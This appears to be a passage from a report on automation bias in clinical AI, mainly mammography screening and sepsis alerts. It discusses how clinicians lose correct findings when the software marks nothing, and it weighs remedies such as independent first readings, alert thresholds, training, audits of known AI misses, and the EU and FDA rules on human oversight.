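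Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned physicians to see the AI result before or after making their own diagnosis. Final accuracy differed by only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance, but the researchers report worse outcomes when the AI was wrong and its result came first. With written explanations, the share of physicians classified as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI result came first. As noted above, this measure partly reflects ordinary mistakes, so the increase is only suggestive.

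Xu and colleagues' comparison may also understate how much it matters in practice whether physicians see the AI's result first. To equalise the effort, they asked the physicians who saw it first to reconsider each case with the result hidden, which few clinicians would do during an ordinary shift.

Even after a careful first reading, a clinician may later drop a correct finding. A radiologist might search the image independently and record a slight distortion, then decide it is just overlapping tissue because the software marked nothing. The Romanian residents could see their earlier ratings and still tended to lower them when the AI reported no findings.

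A stricter rule would let the software add findings but not remove them, which is how radiologists were meant to use it under the old CAD procedure. This would cause more false alarms, because in the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, most of the findings that radiologists withdrew when they had AI were in healthy women. A compromise would be to send a withdrawn finding to a second radiologist, who would see the image before learning that the software had marked nothing. This would keep the useful corrections and add a check on the decisions most likely to turn a correct first impression into a miss by both radiologist and software.

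PRAIM's safety net appeared only when a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal and the software had rated it highly suspicious. This shows that software can intervene after the first judgement without interrupting every reading. However, the same system displayed its "normal" tag from the start. Hiding that tag until the radiologist had finished would keep the safety net and remove the early reassurance.

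Reading images before seeing the AI's output takes extra time, but how much depends on what the programme did before. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the mean reading time fell from 21 seconds without AI to 13 with it. If the whole saving was due to AI, losing it would add about 220 hours per 100,000 examinations. If the software flagged 10,480 of the women examined, as in the earlier screening example, and each flag took another ten seconds to check, that would add about 30 hours. These estimates are rough because the Swedish radiologists had already read the same images once before they read them with AI.

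A programme can still save time overall if radiologists first read the mammograms without AI marks, because the saving in MASAI came mainly from using one radiologist instead of two for most women. An independent first reading may also help a radiologist in court, since mock jurors were less likely to find a breach of duty after two readings than after one.

On a hospital ward, as discussed earlier, this measure works only if staff also carry out checks that don't depend on an alert.

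### Lowering the threshold for an alert

Taib and colleagues recommend setting the AI's thresholds to keep false negatives low. Unlike the previous measures, this reduces the number of patients with disease whom the software fails to flag. It can also help where clinicians don't examine every patient.

Lowering the software's threshold produces more false alarms, which can make clinicians less willing to believe correct alarms. The earlier example had 100,000 women, 600 of them with cancer, and software with 90% sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 95% but reduces specificity to 80%. Readers find 40% of the unflagged cancers at either threshold. They dismiss 5% of the flagged cancers at the original threshold and 10% at the lower one, because they have become used to false marks.

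| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 10,480 | 20,450 |
| Cancers the AI leaves unflagged | 60 | 30 |
| Joint misses | 36 | 18 |
| Flagged cancers that readers dismiss | 27 | 57 |
| Cancers found in total | 537 | 525 |

The number of cancers missed by both reader and software falls by half, but the programme finds 12 fewer cancers overall. If readers continued to dismiss only 5% of flagged cancers, the programme would find about 553 cancers, 16 more than before. The best threshold therefore depends on how readers respond to additional marks as well as on the software's accuracy.

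Some loss of trust is likely, since years of false marks had led the American breast radiologists to dismiss most marks at a glance. More false flags can also make the unflagged images more reassuring, because those images now contain even fewer cancers. But joint misses cannot exceed the number of cancers the software leaves unflagged. In this example, they would fall from 36 to at most 30 at the lower threshold, even if readers found none of the unflagged cancers.

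Marks also take time to check. Nottingham readers spent nine extra seconds on heavily marked cases. If each of the 9,970 additional flags took that long, checking them all would take about 25 hours, not including further tests for the women recalled. Hospital ward staff may be able to handle even fewer extra alerts, since most sepsis alerts are already false at a threshold that catches only 60% of cases. A hospital that lowers the threshold and then mutes repeated alerts to spare its staff could lose much of the benefit.

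### Training clinicians

Training could teach clinicians that a missing flag is only weak evidence that disease is absent, or show them the kinds of disease the software often misses. Patterson and Kunar cite some evidence that such information changes behaviour. In earlier laboratory work, people relied less on CAD when the researchers described it as more fallible. But in the same line of research, people told to ignore the marks still responded to them.

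Much of the evidence on clinicians concerns wrong advice from AI. Pakistani physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when a chatbot's advice contained planted errors. The French radiologists, who had read about their software's typical failures, overturned more false alarms when they knew the marks came from AI, but they also dismissed correct marks. Skitka's training for flight crews reduced commission errors but did not change omission errors.

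One explanation is that trained people can question doubtful advice when they see it, but when advice is missing, they must remember to search without a prompt. General warnings about automation bias may therefore help less than practice with real cases in which the software showed nothing and the clinician then learned what both had missed. Conti and colleagues recommend targeted training, standard workflows and explainable AI, but their paper is a viewpoint and does not test these measures.

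Training also shouldn't teach clinicians to distrust every unflagged result equally, since the software misses some kinds of cancer more often than others. A useful test of training would measure both how many of the software's missed cancers clinicians find and how many of its correct flags they dismiss, because a course that only made clinicians more suspicious could appear successful on the first measure alone.

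### Auditing known AI misses

The local tests that Clauser recommends would show whether a software update had made the AI less accurate, but not whether radiologists had become less attentive to cancers it leaves unmarked. To measure that, a hospital would have to test the radiologists and the software together on cancers the AI is known to miss.

A hospital could find suitable cases by running the software on mammograms from women whose cancers are already known. It would select mammograms with a cancer that a radiologist could see but the software did not mark, then insert copies into the ordinary workload, as Evans and colleagues did in their study of rare cancers. Some radiologists would read them with the AI result and others without it.

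If sensitivity fell by as much as in Nottingham, about 40 readings in each group would give a good chance of detecting the fall. A fall half as large would require about 140 readings in each group. These estimates assume that every reading is independent, so a hospital with few radiologists or cases would need more. The audit should also include healthy cases, because radiologists could do well on the missed cancers by recalling more women.

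Such an audit could also compare the other remedies. For example, a hospital might hide the AI result from half of its radiologists until after their first reading and see whether they find more of the known misses. But an audit reduces harm only if the hospital acts on the result. The test would be too easy if it used only cancers that radiologists found in the past, so some cases should be interval cancers that were visible in hindsight.

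### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware that they may over-rely on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias, and to disregard or override that output. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment. The high-risk requirements for these devices were due to apply from August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028.

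The US FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support describes which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images or supports time-critical decisions is not exempt.

Both rules are easier to apply to a wrong recommendation than to a missing one. A clinician can override a false alarm or review the reasons for a proposed diagnosis, but when a sepsis system raises no alert, there is nothing to override or review. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations, which could include the kinds of disease it tends to miss. Knowing this would help a clinician more than a general statement that AI can make mistakes.

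Even where there is a duty to make people aware of automation bias, awareness may not prevent it. Radiologists treated a missing mark as reassurance despite the warning on the old CAD label. In the selective-prediction experiment, clinicians had to confirm before continuing that the message "the model defers to you" did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. They still left more patients untreated than they did without AI.
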